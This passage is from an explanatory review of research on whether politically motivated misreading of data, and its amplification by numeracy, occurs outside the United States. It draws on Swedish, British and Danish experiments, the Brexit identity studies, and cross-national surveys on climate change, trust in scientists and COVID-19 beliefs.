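The Swedish results are mixed. Lind and colleagues found that, when crime rose, the advantage of nationally oriented people shrank by 4.3 points with each extra correct answer on the numeracy test. This suggests that numeracy reduces the gap instead of amplifying it, but the effect was only marginally significant (p = 0.066). When crime fell, numeracy made no detectable difference to the gap (p = 0.85). An analysis that used the whole worldview scale instead of two groups gave stronger support for the idea that numeracy protects people against bias. Lind and colleagues call their evidence suggestive, which seems about right.

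In the 2019 experiment, Strömbäck and colleagues report that numeracy reduced the bias on refugees and increased it on gender quotas, and they conclude that its role depends on the topic. Taken at face value, their estimates imply that the gap on refugees between people at opposite ends of the worldview scale falls from roughly 39 points among those with no right answers on the numeracy test to 11 points among those with seven. On quotas, the gap rises from roughly 9 to 34 points.

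But neither trend was statistically significant, even at the lenient 10% level. The same people showed opposite trends on two topics, which is also what one would expect from a noisy sample if numeracy had no effect on the gap. The effect may depend on the topic, but these data are poor evidence for that.

Gustafsson and colleagues' results resemble the original experiment in one respect. People with high numeracy scores were right 88.5% of the time on the skin cream problem and 68.3% on the prayer rooms problem, while people with low scores did about equally badly on both. Kahan and colleagues had seen a similar drop among their most numerate participants, but that drop depended on which answer was correct. In the British data, it did not detectably depend on that.

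The clearest report of amplification outside the United States comes from Australia, where Nurse and Grant (2020), in *I'll see it when I believe it*, gave 504 adults data about the risks of climate change and found that highly numerate people interpreted the data in line with their attitudes. This fits the idea that the right topic for this experiment is one that local politics has made divisive.

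The sample was less than half the size of Kahan's, though. In a similar design, that would widen the margin of error on his estimate of amplification from 16 points either way to about 24. Only a very large estimate would be statistically significant in so small a study, so a significant estimate is likely to exaggerate the true effect. A larger Australian repetition could settle whether the effect is real.

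### Public and private services in Denmark

Danish researchers in public administration have studied similar misreadings of figures on how well schools, hospitals and other services perform. Governments publish these figures to help citizens make informed choices, which assumes that people can read them without bias. Baekgaard and Serritzlew (2015) argue in *Interpreting Performance Information* that people often can't, because they interpret even clear figures differently depending on whether the figures fit their existing beliefs, for instance about whether public or private providers do a better job.

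Brogaard, Petersen and Madsen (2024) repeated and extended the study. Their results largely supported the original, but the role of a preference for the public sector differed substantially between the two services they examined. So even within one country and one kind of dispute, a general political attitude doesn't reliably predict who will misread which figures.

These experiments divide people by their beliefs about the services. They show that prior attitudes influence how people read data, but not that people are protecting a group. *Citizens' Motivated Reasoning About Public Performance* (Baekgaard, Serritzlew and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to testing the role of identity. Its experiment, run in Denmark and the United States, looked separately at the influence of party identity and of preferences about who should run services. Before the task, the researchers prompted one group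 to think about politics and another to think about the need for the service. A third group got no prompt.

The political prompt strengthened the influence of both party identity and preferences, and the prompt about need weakened it. A short prompt presumably doesn't change what someone believes about hospitals, so stable prior beliefs alone seem unlikely to explain the result. But the political prompt may also have brought relevant beliefs to mind, as its effect on preferences suggests. The result is modest evidence that identity has an effect of its own.

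### Can anything narrow the gap?

Several of the experiments tried to change how people reasoned, partly to find out where the bias comes from. If people misread tables that contradict their views because they answer on instinct, giving them less time should widen the gap between the groups. Strömbäck and colleagues gave half of their participants only 45 seconds per table. The limit made people about 18 percentage points less likely to read the refugee table correctly and about 7 points less likely to do so for the quota table, but the gap didn't widen noticeably on either.

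Connor and colleagues hoped that active reasoning would help. Before seeing the table, participants spent ten minutes researching the topic online. Half used rbutr, a tool that links articles to rebuttals of them, and the other half searched however they liked. The two groups' performance did not differ significantly (p = 0.53), but some participants reported that rbutr broke down or was hard to use, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. Every participant did research first, so the experiment can't show whether either kind of research helped. Reading about immigration may even have reminded people of the views they already held.

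Gustafsson and colleagues got a more useful result by making the table easier to read. In their first experiment, participants saw the same table again with written instructions that worked out all the percentages. Accuracy rose from 53% to 63%, but the bias shrank only slightly, and the researchers suspect that many people skipped the text. In a second experiment, with 1,004 participants, they printed the percentages inside the table, and the bias dropped substantially. All participants got the help on their second attempt, so some of the improvement could come from seeing the table a second time.

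*Role of Evidence in Politics*, an experiment with 954 Danish politicians, found that their prior attitudes biased how they interpreted information. The researchers had expected more evidence to reduce this bias, but it increased it. Extra figures may give people more material to interpret in their favour, whereas a percentage they can read at a glance leaves less room for this. *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, which studied the effect of requiring people to justify their interpretations, found the bias harder to reduce in politicians than in the general public.

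Some wrong answers may also come from people who read the figures correctly but report the answer they prefer. Another experiment on refugees, *Learning Facts About Migration*, gave some respondents a response format that encouraged them to report their conclusions truthfully. The format closed only part of the gap between people whose attitudes the information challenged and everyone else. Most of the error therefore seems to be misreading, which in this case was strongest among voters with very negative attitudes to asylum seekers.

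### How well do the two claims hold up?

Some European researchers tested Americans. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) work in Sweden but tested 1,500 Americans in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel (2021) work in Germany but recruited Americans for *The role of motivated science reception and numeracy*. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) aimed to check the original finding, not to compare countries. According to Strömbäck and colleagues, this large replication did not reproduce ability amplification.

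The table below lists the non-American versions of the experiment that are relevant to both claims. The gaps for Lind, Connor and Gustafsson are calculated from the published results.

| Study | Participants | Political topic | How the groups differ | Accuracy gap | Did numeracy widen it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lind and colleagues | 1,015 in Sweden | Refugees and crime | National or global orientation | 19 points | No; it may have narrowed it |
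| Strömbäck and colleagues | 1,211 in Sweden | Refugees and crime | National or global orientation | 14 points, one direction tested | Not significantly; leaned towards narrowing |
| Strömbäck and colleagues | The same 1,211 | Gender quotas and company results | Equality or free choice in hiring | 13 points, one direction tested | Not significantly; leaned towards widening |
| Connor and colleagues | 746, mostly in Britain | Entry policy and radicalisation | Cultural worldviews | Roughly 16 points | No, but the sample was too small to tell |
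| Gustafsson and colleagues, first experiment | 974 in the UK, of whom 323 analysed | Prayer rooms and extremism | Right-wing authoritarianism | 21 points at the first attempt | No, but the sample was too small to tell |
| Nurse and Grant | 504 in Australia | Climate change | Attitudes to climate change | Found | Yes, in a small sample |

The accuracy gap is clearly not unique to the United States. The Swedish evidence is the strongest because the gap appeared in two sizeable samples and, in one of them, whichever way the results pointed. The British evidence is weaker but consistent with it. Since Sweden has many parties, the results also count against the idea that a gap requires two opposing parties, although a gap between nationally and globally oriented people is not a gap between parties.

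The European gaps look larger than the 9.3 points that Stagnaro and colleagues found in the United States, but this doesn't show that Europeans are more biased. Stagnaro and colleagues averaged over everybody, while Lind and colleagues left out the neutral fifth of their sample and Gustafsson and colleagues left out two thirds of theirs. If the neutral Swedes had no gap, the Swedish average would fall from 19 to about 15 points. The choice of topic also matters. Maguire and colleagues found no gap between American Democrats and Republicans on lockdowns, masks, vaccines or the drug hydroxychloroquine, even though the parties disagreed bitterly about COVID-19. The same research group found a gap in Sweden, but that doesn't show that Swedes are more partisan than Americans.

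It is much less certain how much of the European gap is identity-protective. Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate the influence of the group from what participants already believed about the specific claim, but none of the Swedish or British analyses did. The evidence is also narrow, because all the political topics in the Swedish and British studies except gender quotas concerned immigrants or Muslims, and both countries are wealthy, long-established democracies in north-west Europe.

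European experiments give little support to ability amplification, the idea that more numerate people are more biased when they read political data. Four experiments tested for it with five political tables. Only the result on gender quotas leaned towards it, and that trend was not significant. Each experiment alone is too weak to exclude a moderate effect, but the best American sample didn't show the effect either, so there is no reason to expect one. The safest assumption for now is that numerate Europeans read political data more accurately than less numerate Europeans but are about as biased.

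## Which identities matter where there are many parties?

In the Swedish refugee experiment, the gap between nationally and globally oriented participants was larger than the gap between the same participants sorted by left and right. Perhaps party loyalty does little to distort how people read facts in a country with many parties, and other loyalties matter more. Political scientists have run many experiments on party loyalty in such countries, but most tested whether voters adopt their party's policies, not whether they misread facts.

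### Policies and facts

Two Danish experiments on care for the elderly tested how party labels affect people's responses to an argument. In *Political parties, motivated reasoning and issue framing effects*, Slothuus and de Vreese (2010) gave people a news article about letting private companies take over more home care. One version argued that this would improve quality. Some participants read that the Social Democrats were making the argument, and others read the same text attributed to the Liberals. Slothuus and de Vreese expected people to follow an argument more readily when it came from their own party, especially on issues the parties fight over. Some people moved away from the argument when a party they disliked made it.

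Christensen and Moynihan instead showed Danish city councillors and members of the public a table of user satisfaction and asked which provider of elder care had performed best, a question with a correct answer. A Social Democrat makes a factual error if she reads the table and picks the worse-rated provider, but not if she opposes private home care because her party does. Only the factual error is evidence for identity-protective cognition.

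Following a party on policy can also be sensible. Most people have no time to study the contracts for home care, so they may treat a party's view like the advice of a friend with similar values. Petersen, Slothuus and Togeby, three political scientists at Aarhus University, argue that competition between parties shows citizens which values are at stake, so they can take the side closest to their principles. They found strong support for this in an experiment within a nationally representative survey. The competing explanation is that a party's name stirs up loyalty, which leads supporters to follow whatever the party proposes. Both explanations predict that people will move towards their party's position, so we can't tell from that movement alone which is right.

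These experiments are still useful, because a party that can move its supporters on policy can probably also make a factual claim a sign of membership. Brader, Tucker and Duell (2013), in *Which Parties Can Lead Opinion?*, considered three traits that might give a party this influence: how old it is, whether it is in government and how clear its ideology is. For example, voters may be surer of what an old party stands for. *Following the Party's Lead*, from the same line of research, reports survey experiments in Britain, Hungary and Poland.

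Italy's 2013 election was a hard test of whether parties can lead their supporters' opinions, because new parties had just become important and old party loyalties were weakening. Brader, De Sio and colleagues (2020), in *Where You Lead, I Will Follow*, told voters where parties stood on three prominent issues and found large effects on all three. At least in that campaign, supporters of every major party followed its lead, whether the party was old or new, in government or in opposition, or ideologically clear or vague.

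In a Canadian experiment with students, Merolla, Stephenson and Zechmeister found that learning the Liberal Party's position hardly affected opinions. Learning the Conservatives' position seemed to make Conservative supporters more liberal on some issues. Only the New Democratic Party influenced its supporters as the researchers expected. Students may have weaker party ties than older voters, so the experiment is weak evidence about Canadians in general. But the contrast with Italy suggests that the number of parties alone doesn't determine how much influence they have.

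### When both sides accept the figures

Bisgaard (2019) comes closer to the question, because he gave partisans facts and then checked whether they accepted them. His paper, *How Getting the Facts Right Can Fuel Partisan Motivated Reasoning*, reports four randomised experiments in the United States and Denmark. Participants read either good or bad news about economic growth, then rated the state of the economy and said who was responsible for it.

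Supporters of different parties changed their view of the economy in the same way but assigned credit and blame differently. They credited their own party for growth and blamed somebody else for a downturn. Bisgaard then gave them credible arguments for and against holding the government responsible, which did little to reduce the bias. How persuasive people found an argument depended heavily on whether the economy seemed to be doing well or badly. Participants who answered open questions that didn't mention the president or the government came up with convenient explanations by themselves.

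Something similar happened in Britain after the financial crisis of 2007–8. According to earlier work by Bisgaard, Labour and Conservative supporters came to agree that the economy was doing badly but disagreed about who was to blame.

This is evidence against the view that partisans reject every unwelcome fact, in Denmark or in the United States. It also shows that the accuracy gap can miss the influence of identity. A researcher who asked only whether the economy had grown would find no gap and might conclude that identity played no role, although it strongly influenced the next step of the reasoning. The kind of fact probably matters too. A reader can do little with a single growth figure except believe or doubt it, but interpreting the tables in the handgun and refugee experiments takes several steps, and a reader can go wrong at any of them.

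But selective blame doesn't prove a wish to protect one's party either. Suppose a woman has watched politics for years and has good reasons to think the government competent. She can reasonably suspect that its policies helped when growth picks up, and look for a cause abroad when growth falls. Her opponent, who thinks the government incompetent, can reason just as carefully and reach the opposite conclusions. How persuasive each of them finds the argument that "it wasn't the government" would also change with the news. This is the difficulty with prior beliefs again, and it is worse here because no table shows who deserves the credit.

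The bias also has limits. In surveys from Denmark and the United Kingdom, even government supporters held the government more responsible than the opposition, whether the outcome was good or bad.

People can respond differently to a fact depending on who delivers it, for reasons that have little to do with identity. In *Credible Sources and Sophisticated Voters*, Alt, Lassen and Marshall (2015) gave Danish voters an unemployment forecast and varied whether it came from the central bank, the government or the main opposition party. Politically sophisticated voters noticed that these sources differed in credibility. Trusting a central bank more than a party competing for votes is ordinary good judgement. An experimenter who attributes a statistic to a party therefore can't easily tell whether people discount it out of loyalty or because parties have a reason to exaggerate.

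### Leavers and Remainers

In June 2016, 52% of British voters chose to leave the European Union, although the Conservative government and Labour, the main opposition party, had both backed remaining. The Conservatives were divided, though, and several cabinet ministers campaigned to leave. The referendum created two political identities, Leave and Remain, that didn't match the parties, so Britain is a good place to compare party loyalty with another kind of loyalty.

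The Leave and Remain identities were new. In 2015, fewer than 10% of people in Britain named the EU as one of the two most important issues facing the country. The words "Leave" and "Remain" came from an official decision to make the ballot question clearer. In *Divided by the Vote*, Hobolt, Leeper and Tilley (2020) looked for an older version of the identity and found a 2005 survey in which 15% of people described themselves as Eurosceptic when prompted. Only a fifth of those people felt they had a lot more in common with fellow Eurosceptics than with others.

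By September 2017, 75% of people in a YouGov survey thought of themselves as Leavers or Remainers, and 74% identified with a party. Brexit identities were also at least as stable as party identities. Between July 2016 and June 2017, 87% of people in a large panel kept the same Brexit identity and 81% the same party identity.

The two overlapped surprisingly little. In January 2018, only 35% of Leavers identified as Conservatives and only 36% of Remainers identified with Labour.

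Kahan's theory applies to an identity only if people who hold it stand to lose something socially by disagreeing with their group. Hobolt and colleagues have some evidence on this from the YouGov survey, in which 45% of Leavers and 30% of Remainers said they would be happy for their child to marry someone from the other side. Partisans were even less welcoming, at 24% of Conservatives and 19% of Labour supporters. Just over half of Leavers and Remainers were happy to talk politics with the other side.

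Hobolt and colleagues also asked people to choose between invented candidates for two positions, head of the BBC and lodger in their own home. Each participant saw five pairs of candidates, whose age, hobbies, career, party and Brexit vote varied at random. Labour-supporting Remainers chose a fellow Remainer to run the BBC nearly 60% of the time and a Leaver less than 40% of the time. In both experiments, a candidate's Brexit vote influenced people's choices more than the candidate's party did.

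None of this concerns facts, but in January 2018 the researchers also asked 1,418 people how the economy had done over the past year, on a scale from 1 (a lot worse) to 5 (a lot better). They estimated the influence of party and Brexit identity at the same time. Adding their estimates gives these average ratings.

| | Leaver | Remainer |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 3.07 | 2.34 |
| Labour | 2.49 | 1.76 |
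| No party | 2.79 | 2.06 |

Leavers and Remainers of the same party differed by 0.73, and Conservatives and Labour supporters on the same side of Brexit differed by 0.58. Conservative Remainers were about as gloomy as Labour Leavers, even though the Conservatives were in government. These calculations assume that Brexit had the same influence in every party. People with no party, whom researchers often leave out of studies of partisans, also differed by Brexit identity.

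These ratings alone can't show that either side misread anything. Leavers and Remainers might have disagreed about the economy for years, or lived in places with different economic conditions.

### Before and after the vote

In *A Tale of Two Peoples*, Sorace and Hobolt (2020) could check what people had thought earlier because they used a British panel survey, which interviewed about 30,000 people in each of 14 waves between 2014 and 2018. Before the referendum, people who intended to vote Leave and people who intended to vote Remain rated the economy almost identically, after accounting for party, education, income, gender and age. When the survey next asked about the economy over the past twelve months, at the end of 2016, Remainers were 0.42 points more pessimistic on a five-point scale than people without a side, and Leavers were 0.24 points more optimistic. The gap later narrowed somewhat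 but did not close.

The same gap opened within the parties. Conservatives who favoured remaining became more pessimistic, although their own party was in power. The result also held when Sorace and Hobolt sorted people by the vote they reported just after the referendum, so it doesn't simply reflect people switching to Remain after losing faith in the economy.

In one respect, this is better evidence than the table experiments can provide. The two sides started with the same opinion of the economy, so different prior beliefs about it can't explain why their opinions later diverged. But they did have different beliefs about Brexit, and a Remainer who expected leaving to do damage had reason to worry once Leave had won. Asking about the past twelve months reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because some of those months came after the vote and people could interpret economic news in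 light of what they expected.

On immigration, by contrast, the two sides already perceived the rates very differently before the referendum, so the vote can't have created that divide. After the vote, Leavers came to think immigration was lower, as their campaign had promised it would be, although the country had not yet left the EU and little had changed. If they had simply kept their earlier beliefs, they would still have thought immigration was high. A plausible explanation is that they wanted to believe their victory was having an effect.

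Sorace and Hobolt attribute these shifts to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash with one another or with what they have done. Someone who voted Remain to protect the economy may be more comfortable believing the economy is doing badly after Leave won. Unlike Kahan's explanation, this one doesn't depend on people fearing they will lose their friends' trust. In line with Sorace and Hobolt's account, the gap appeared among people who had voted and not among those who hadn't, even when they looked only at people who knew a lot about the EU. But voters may also have more politically minded friends than non-voters, so this doesn't rule out social pressure.

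They then tried to strengthen the identity directly. In July 2018 YouGov ran their experiment with 3,267 people. Half were first asked whether they thought of themselves as a Leaver, a Remainer or neither, to remind them of their side. Separately, half read a statement, based on official statistics, that the economy was growing at 1.2% a year, the slowest rate since 2012. Everyone then guessed how Britain's growth ranked among 34 developed countries.

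The correct answer was 32nd. According to a London School of Economics summary, Leavers put Britain 15th on average and Remainers put it 18th. The reminder moved Leavers' guesses 2.8 places towards the top, which would roughly double the gap. With both the reminder and the statistics, the shift was 1.7 places. The statistics alone made both sides slightly more pessimistic and left the gap unchanged.

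Both groups were far off. Because Britain's true rank was near the bottom, the gloomier group was bound to come closer, so Remainers' smaller error doesn't show that they judged the economy more honestly. A fair comparison would need a year in which Britain ranked near the top.

The statistics didn't close the gap, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Readers can't tell from a growth rate of 1.2% where Britain ranks unless they also know how fast the other countries are growing. Both sides also moved in the same direction by about the same amount, as two careful readers with different starting points might. Sorace and Hobolt suggest that Leavers may have noticed the growth and Remainers the slowdown. That is possible, but then we would expect the two sides to move apart.

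The reminder is stronger evidence because it contained no information about the economy. If it changed people's guesses, it did so by making them think about their side. This is about the most direct evidence available that an identity other than party can change answers to a factual question in a multiparty country. It can't show whether people believed their answers. Someone who has just declared herself a Leaver may give an optimistic guess to support her side, especially when she has no idea of the true figure.

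### How sorting by party can hide the effect

Suppose researchers give a table about Brexit to people in a country where everyone is a Leaver or a Remainer. People answer correctly 60% of the time when the answer suits their side and 40% when it doesn't, regardless of party, so the true accuracy gap is 20 points. Now suppose that 60% of Conservatives and 35% of Labour supporters are Leavers, and the researchers know only people's parties.

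When the correct answer favours Leave, Conservatives score 0.60 × 60 + 0.40 × 40 = 52%. Labour supporters score 0.35 × 60 + 0.65 × 40 = 47%. The researchers find a gap of 5 points, a quarter of the true one. In general:

measured gap = true gap × (share of Leavers in one party − share of Leavers in the other)

If both parties had the same share of Leavers, the measured gap would be zero however biased people were.

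A smaller gap is also harder to detect. If half of all answers are correct, a study needs about 200 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point gap at the usual 5% significance level, but about 3,100 for a 5-point gap. Most of the European experiments had around 1,000 participants. A team that grouped them by party could easily have detected no gap and concluded that identity-protective cognition doesn't occur outside the United States.

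In the United States the problem is smaller because party lines up with many other divisions. If 90% of one party and 10% of the other took the same side, the researchers in the example would measure 16 of the 20 points. So the same psychological tendency, studied by the same method, could look more than three times as strong in the United States as in Britain.

Sorting people by party can also lead researchers to attribute to party an effect that has another cause. In the example, party loyalty had no effect, yet Conservative and Labour supporters differed by 5 points. Measuring both identities, as Hobolt and colleagues did, helps separate their effects.

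Being free to choose the grouping makes false positives more likely. If a researcher tests party, religion, region, class and Brexit, and none has a real effect, she still has about a 23% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap, assuming the five tests are independent. She should choose the grouping before seeing the answers and report the results for the others as well.

A subtler problem arises when researchers choose a group that people join by holding an opinion. Being a Leaver partly means believing certain things about the EU, so on a question about the effects of leaving, group membership and prior belief are nearly the same thing. The economy was a good subject for Sorace and Hobolt because the two sides had agreed about it beforehand, which was not true of refugees in the Swedish experiment.

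Brexit may also be an unusually favourable case. Many countries hold frequent referendums, but few of those votes create lasting camps. Hobolt and colleagues suspect that the Brexit identities lasted because the vote cut across party lines. They name Catalan independence as another issue that might produce such identities in Spain. Their British data end in 2019, and they saw two ways the divide could stop mattering separately from party. People could stop caring about it, or the parties could take clear sides and voters could switch parties to match. In the second case, party would again become a good way to sort people in Britain, although the underlying division would be the same.

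## Are scientific questions as politically divided elsewhere?

The Brexit vote gave many Britons a new identity, but most public questions never do. To find out whether scientific questions have become tied to politics in other countries, researchers can ask people in many countries the same survey questions. These surveys cover far more of the world than the table experiments, most of which come from the United States, Sweden and Britain.

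Surveys measure how far apart the beliefs of left and right are, while the table experiments measure the errors people make in reading the evidence in front of them. The two sides can disagree widely without anyone misreading evidence, and they can agree on one topic while misreading tables about another.

### Climate change in 25 countries

In spring 2016, three researchers at the University of Queensland in Australia surveyed 5,323 people in 25 countries and territories. They dropped 1,291 who failed an attention check, which left about 160 per place. They measured climate scepticism with one question about the causes of climate change. The survey also included five scales: left to right, liberal to conservative, Kahan's two worldview scales, and belief in four conspiracy theories.

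The table gives the correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, between each measure and climate scepticism. A positive number means that people further to the right, or higher on the measure, were more sceptical, and 0 means no relationship. The averages weight each country equally.

| Scale | United States | Average of the other 24 | Range among the other 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 0.44 | 0.08 | −0.20 (India) to 0.30 (Australia) |
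| Liberal to conservative | 0.33 | 0.06 | −0.14 (India) to 0.28 (Canada) |
| Hierarchy | 0.39 | 0.09 | −0.15 (India) to 0.36 (Australia) |
| Individualism | 0.29 | 0.07 | −0.17 (Hong Kong) to 0.25 (Sweden) |
| Conspiracy beliefs | 0.22 | −0.03 | −0.16 (Canada, Mexico) to 0.19 (Singapore) |

A correlation of 0.44 means that left–right position accounts for about 19% of the variation in scepticism, while a correlation of 0.08 means it accounts for less than 1%. The United States had the highest correlation on every scale and was the only country where all five were statistically significant. Australia came next, with three significant correlations.

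Still, the United States seems to be at the high end of a range rather than an exception. Hierarchical Australians were almost as sceptical, relative to their compatriots, as hierarchical Americans, and the divide between liberals and conservatives was nearly as large in Canada as in the United States.

About three quarters of the correlations were not significant, but with samples this small, that is not strong evidence that political division was absent. With 160 people, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.15 either way, and a sample of that size would miss a true correlation of 0.15 slightly more than half the time. The averages across the 24 countries other than the United States are much more reliable than any single country's figure.

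The Queensland team found that right-wing views and climate scepticism were more strongly linked in countries with high carbon emissions per person, which they treat as a rough sign of dependence on fossil fuels. Companies with more to lose have a stronger motive to fund campaigns against climate science, which citizens have more reason to believe if they expect to make sacrifices.

*Right-wing ideology reduces the effects of education on climate change beliefs* (Czarnek, Kossowska and Szwed, 2020) reanalysed the 25-country survey and found the same pattern. But across 22 countries in the 2016 European Social Survey, emissions had no significant effect on how strongly left–right position predicted the belief that humans cause climate change (p = 0.79). The pattern in the 25-country survey may therefore be due to something else that Australia, Canada and the United States have in common, such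 as prominent politicians who attacked climate science.

### Does education close the divide?

American researchers had found that more educated people on the left are more likely to accept climate science, while on the right education makes little difference or even goes with more denial. This resembles ability amplification, since the pattern would leave the two sides further apart among graduates than among people who left school early.

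Czarnek and colleagues looked for the pattern in 64 countries, among more than 100,000 people according to Science in Poland's *Education and political views*. In countries at low and middle levels of development, better-educated people were more likely to accept climate science, whatever their politics. In highly developed countries, right-wing views weakened this effect but did not reverse it. In Science in Poland, the team call the reversal very rare and mainly American. Poland showed little sign of a political divide in 2016, and education mattered more than politics.

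In estimates from Czarnek and colleagues' supplement, education among Europeans in 2016 was about half as strongly linked to awareness of climate change on the cultural right (0.16) as on the cultural left (0.30). The supplement also covers a worldwide survey from 2005–2009. In high-emission countries, education was linked to greater concern on the left (0.07) but had no detectable link to concern on the right (0.01). In low-emission countries, the link was slightly stronger on the right (0.11) than on the left (0.08).

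In some rich countries, educated people are more divided than uneducated people, as ability amplification would predict. But education isn't the same as reasoning skill. Graduates probably also follow politics more closely, so they are more likely to know what their side thinks about the climate. The surveys also measured people at only one point in time, so they can't show whether more schooling would change anybody's mind.

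The kind of knowledge may also matter. In a 2016 comparison of six countries, Shi and colleagues found that people who knew more about the causes of climate change were more concerned about it, but people who knew more about its physical characteristics were not. Measuring years of schooling does not distinguish between these two kinds of knowledge.

### Trust in climate scientists

More recent surveys have measured trust in scientists. Remsö, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in climate scientists is associated with political ideology*, analysed answers from 10,641 people in 26 countries and found that people on the right trusted climate scientists less. The relationship was stronger in English-speaking countries and, in an exploratory analysis, in richer and more democratic ones. Columbia Public Health reports that the right was less trusting in 22 of the countries, the left was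 less trusting in China and Indonesia, and politics made no difference in Egypt and Georgia.

Right-wing people who distrust climate scientists may distrust scientists in general, rather than climate scientists in particular. *Gaps in public trust between scientists and climate scientists* (Ghasemi, Cologna and colleagues, 2025) compares trust in the two groups, using ratings of both from 69,534 people in 68 countries. Trust in climate scientists averaged 3.50 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly below the 3.62 for scientists in general. The right's distrust was specific to climate scientists in many countries, but not all. In 28 countries, right-wing views were a stronger negative predictor of trust in climate scientists than of trust in scientists generally. In 16 countries, they were a stronger positive predictor of trust in climate scientists, and in the remaining 24 there was no reliable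 difference.

These comparisons are weaker because a single question measured trust in climate scientists, while a twelve-item questionnaire measured trust in scientists. "Left" and "right" also don't mean the same thing everywhere. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) used data from the same project and found that the link between politics and trust depends on the country and on whether people place themselves on a left-right or a liberal-conservative scale.

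Climate change may also give a one-sided picture, because its political implications are awkward mainly for the right. Rekker (2025), in *A four-level model of political polarization over science*, asked 5,306 people in ten European countries about six scientific claims. The right was likely to dislike the claims that humans cause global warming and that gender differences in behaviour come more from upbringing than biology. The left was likely to dislike the claims that genetically modified food is safe and that higher taxes on top incomes can reduce government revenue. The other two, about antibiotics and the expansion of the universe, were politically neutral.

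Right-wing Europeans trusted science in general less than left-wing Europeans did, which tends to lower their trust in any claim scientists make. Once Rekker accounted for this, left and right were similarly prone to reject claims that went against their ideology. That fits identity-protective cognition, which should affect every group that has a belief to defend.

But two things complicate this result. Economists agree that taxes can become so high that raising them reduces revenue, but most dispute that the United States is at that point, so some left-wing distrust of the tax claim may be sound judgement. The adjustment also assumes that people's view of science shapes their view of particular claims. If some people came to distrust science because they disliked what climate scientists told them, part of the dispute over climate change would show up as general distrust.

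### One pandemic in three countries

COVID-19 made the comparison easier because every country faced the same new disease at nearly the same time. Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues (2021), in *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States*, surveyed between 640 and 690 people in each country on 24 March 2020. In December they surveyed new British and American samples of about the same size, but no Canadians. They recruited everyone through Prolific, so the samples share a source but don't represent whole populations.

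The researchers asked people how strongly they believed false claims about the virus, how risky they thought it was, and how they planned to behave. The table shows how each answer correlated with being conservative.

| | Canada, March | UK, March | US, March | UK, December | US, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in false claims | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Sense of risk | −0.26 | −0.02 | −0.36 | −0.18 | −0.54 |
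| Intention to take precautions | −0.17 | 0.07 | −0.15 | −0.02 | −0.36 |
| Intention to be vaccinated | not asked | not asked | not asked | −0.06 | −0.35 |

By December the political divide over false claims was more than twice as large in the United States as in Britain. American conservatives were clearly more hesitant than liberals about vaccination, while British conservatives were not. But political division over risk grew almost as much in Britain as in the United States between March and December, with the correlation rising by 0.16 and 0.18 respectively. Some of the change in both countries may come from the questions, because Pennycook and colleagues cut the list of false claims from 21 to 12 and the risk questions from eight to four.

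Political leaders' behaviour is an obvious explanation. Donald Trump compared the virus to ordinary flu and contradicted his own experts, whereas Boris Johnson mostly deferred to his. Canada fits this explanation less well. An early study of Twitter found no Canadian party whose members of parliament played down the pandemic, yet Canadian conservatives were almost as sceptical as American ones in March. Pennycook and colleagues note that American culture wars tend to spread to Canada. If so, a question can become political in a country whose own leaders agree about it.

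They also tested whether better reasoners were more politically divided. Their measure of cognitive sophistication combined scientific knowledge, numeracy, resistance to meaningless but profound-sounding sentences, and the cognitive reflection test. That test uses questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as what place you are in after overtaking the runner in second place (second, not first). In March, people who scored higher on the combined measure believed fewer false claims in all three countries, with correlations of −0.34 in Canada, −0.40 in Britain and −0.46 in the United States. This relationship was the same for liberals and conservatives, so there was no sign of ability amplification in any of the three countries.

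By December the American results had changed. The correlation between sophistication and belief in false claims was −0.43 among people who identified strongly as Democrats, but only −0.21 among strong Republicans. More sophisticated Democrats also thought the virus riskier (0.32), but more sophisticated Republicans did not (−0.07). In both parties, more sophisticated people still tended to hold fewer false beliefs, but the gap between the parties was wider among them than among less sophisticated people. This pattern for false claims appeared when the researchers measured party identity and disappeared when they used the liberal–conservative scale instead. They reported this test only for Americans in December, so it can't show whether the same thing happened in Britain.

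Maglić, Pavlović and Franc (2021), in *Analytic Thinking and Political Orientation in the Corona Crisis*, extended the comparison to 12,490 people in 17 countries. They found that political orientation was not substantially related to distancing, hand washing or support for restrictions. Open-minded thinking predicted all three, and they found no evidence that its effect depended on a country's politics. They may have found less division partly because they asked about conduct and policy. In the Canadian, British and American surveys, conservatism was also more weakly linked to precautions than to belief in false claims.

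### Different news or different loyalties?

Pennycook and colleagues doubt that identity explains the American divide. They suggest that Americans on the left and right may simply get different information.

Suppose ten studies have tested a drug, and six suggest that it works while four suggest that it doesn't. One newspaper reports only the six, and another only the four. Two people start at even odds and each read a different paper, and every study they read about doubles the odds in the direction it points. The first reader ends up with odds of 64 to 1 that the drug works, and the second with odds of 16 to 1 that it doesn't. Someone who read all ten studies would reach odds of 4 to 1 that it works, or 80%. If neither reader knew that their paper was selective, both reasoned properly, without trying to please anybody.

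The survey offers some support for this account. In the March data, American conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe false claims. When Pennycook and colleagues controlled for which news outlets people trusted, political ideology no longer predicted belief in false claims (0.07, p = 0.14), but trust in conservative outlets such as Fox News did (0.34). In December, ideology still predicted belief, but trust in conservative outlets was about twice as strong a predictor. The wider divide among sophisticated Americans also shrank, from 0.11 to 0.08, and was no longer quite statistically significant.

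In Britain, trusting right-leaning papers such as the *Daily Mail* was unrelated to believing false claims. Britons who trusted right-leaning outlets also tended to trust left-leaning ones (a correlation of 0.53 in December), whereas among Americans the two were practically unrelated (−0.05). British newspapers probably did not give their readers sharply different accounts of the pandemic.

The analysis can't settle the matter, partly because trusting an outlet isn't the same as reading or watching it. The belief may also come first, as when someone who has decided that the virus is harmless stops trusting a channel that keeps reporting deaths. And if a Republican trusts Fox News because the people around him do, his identity still influences his beliefs, even if he reasons carefully from what he hears there. Adjusting for trust then removes part of the effect that the researcher wants to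 measure.

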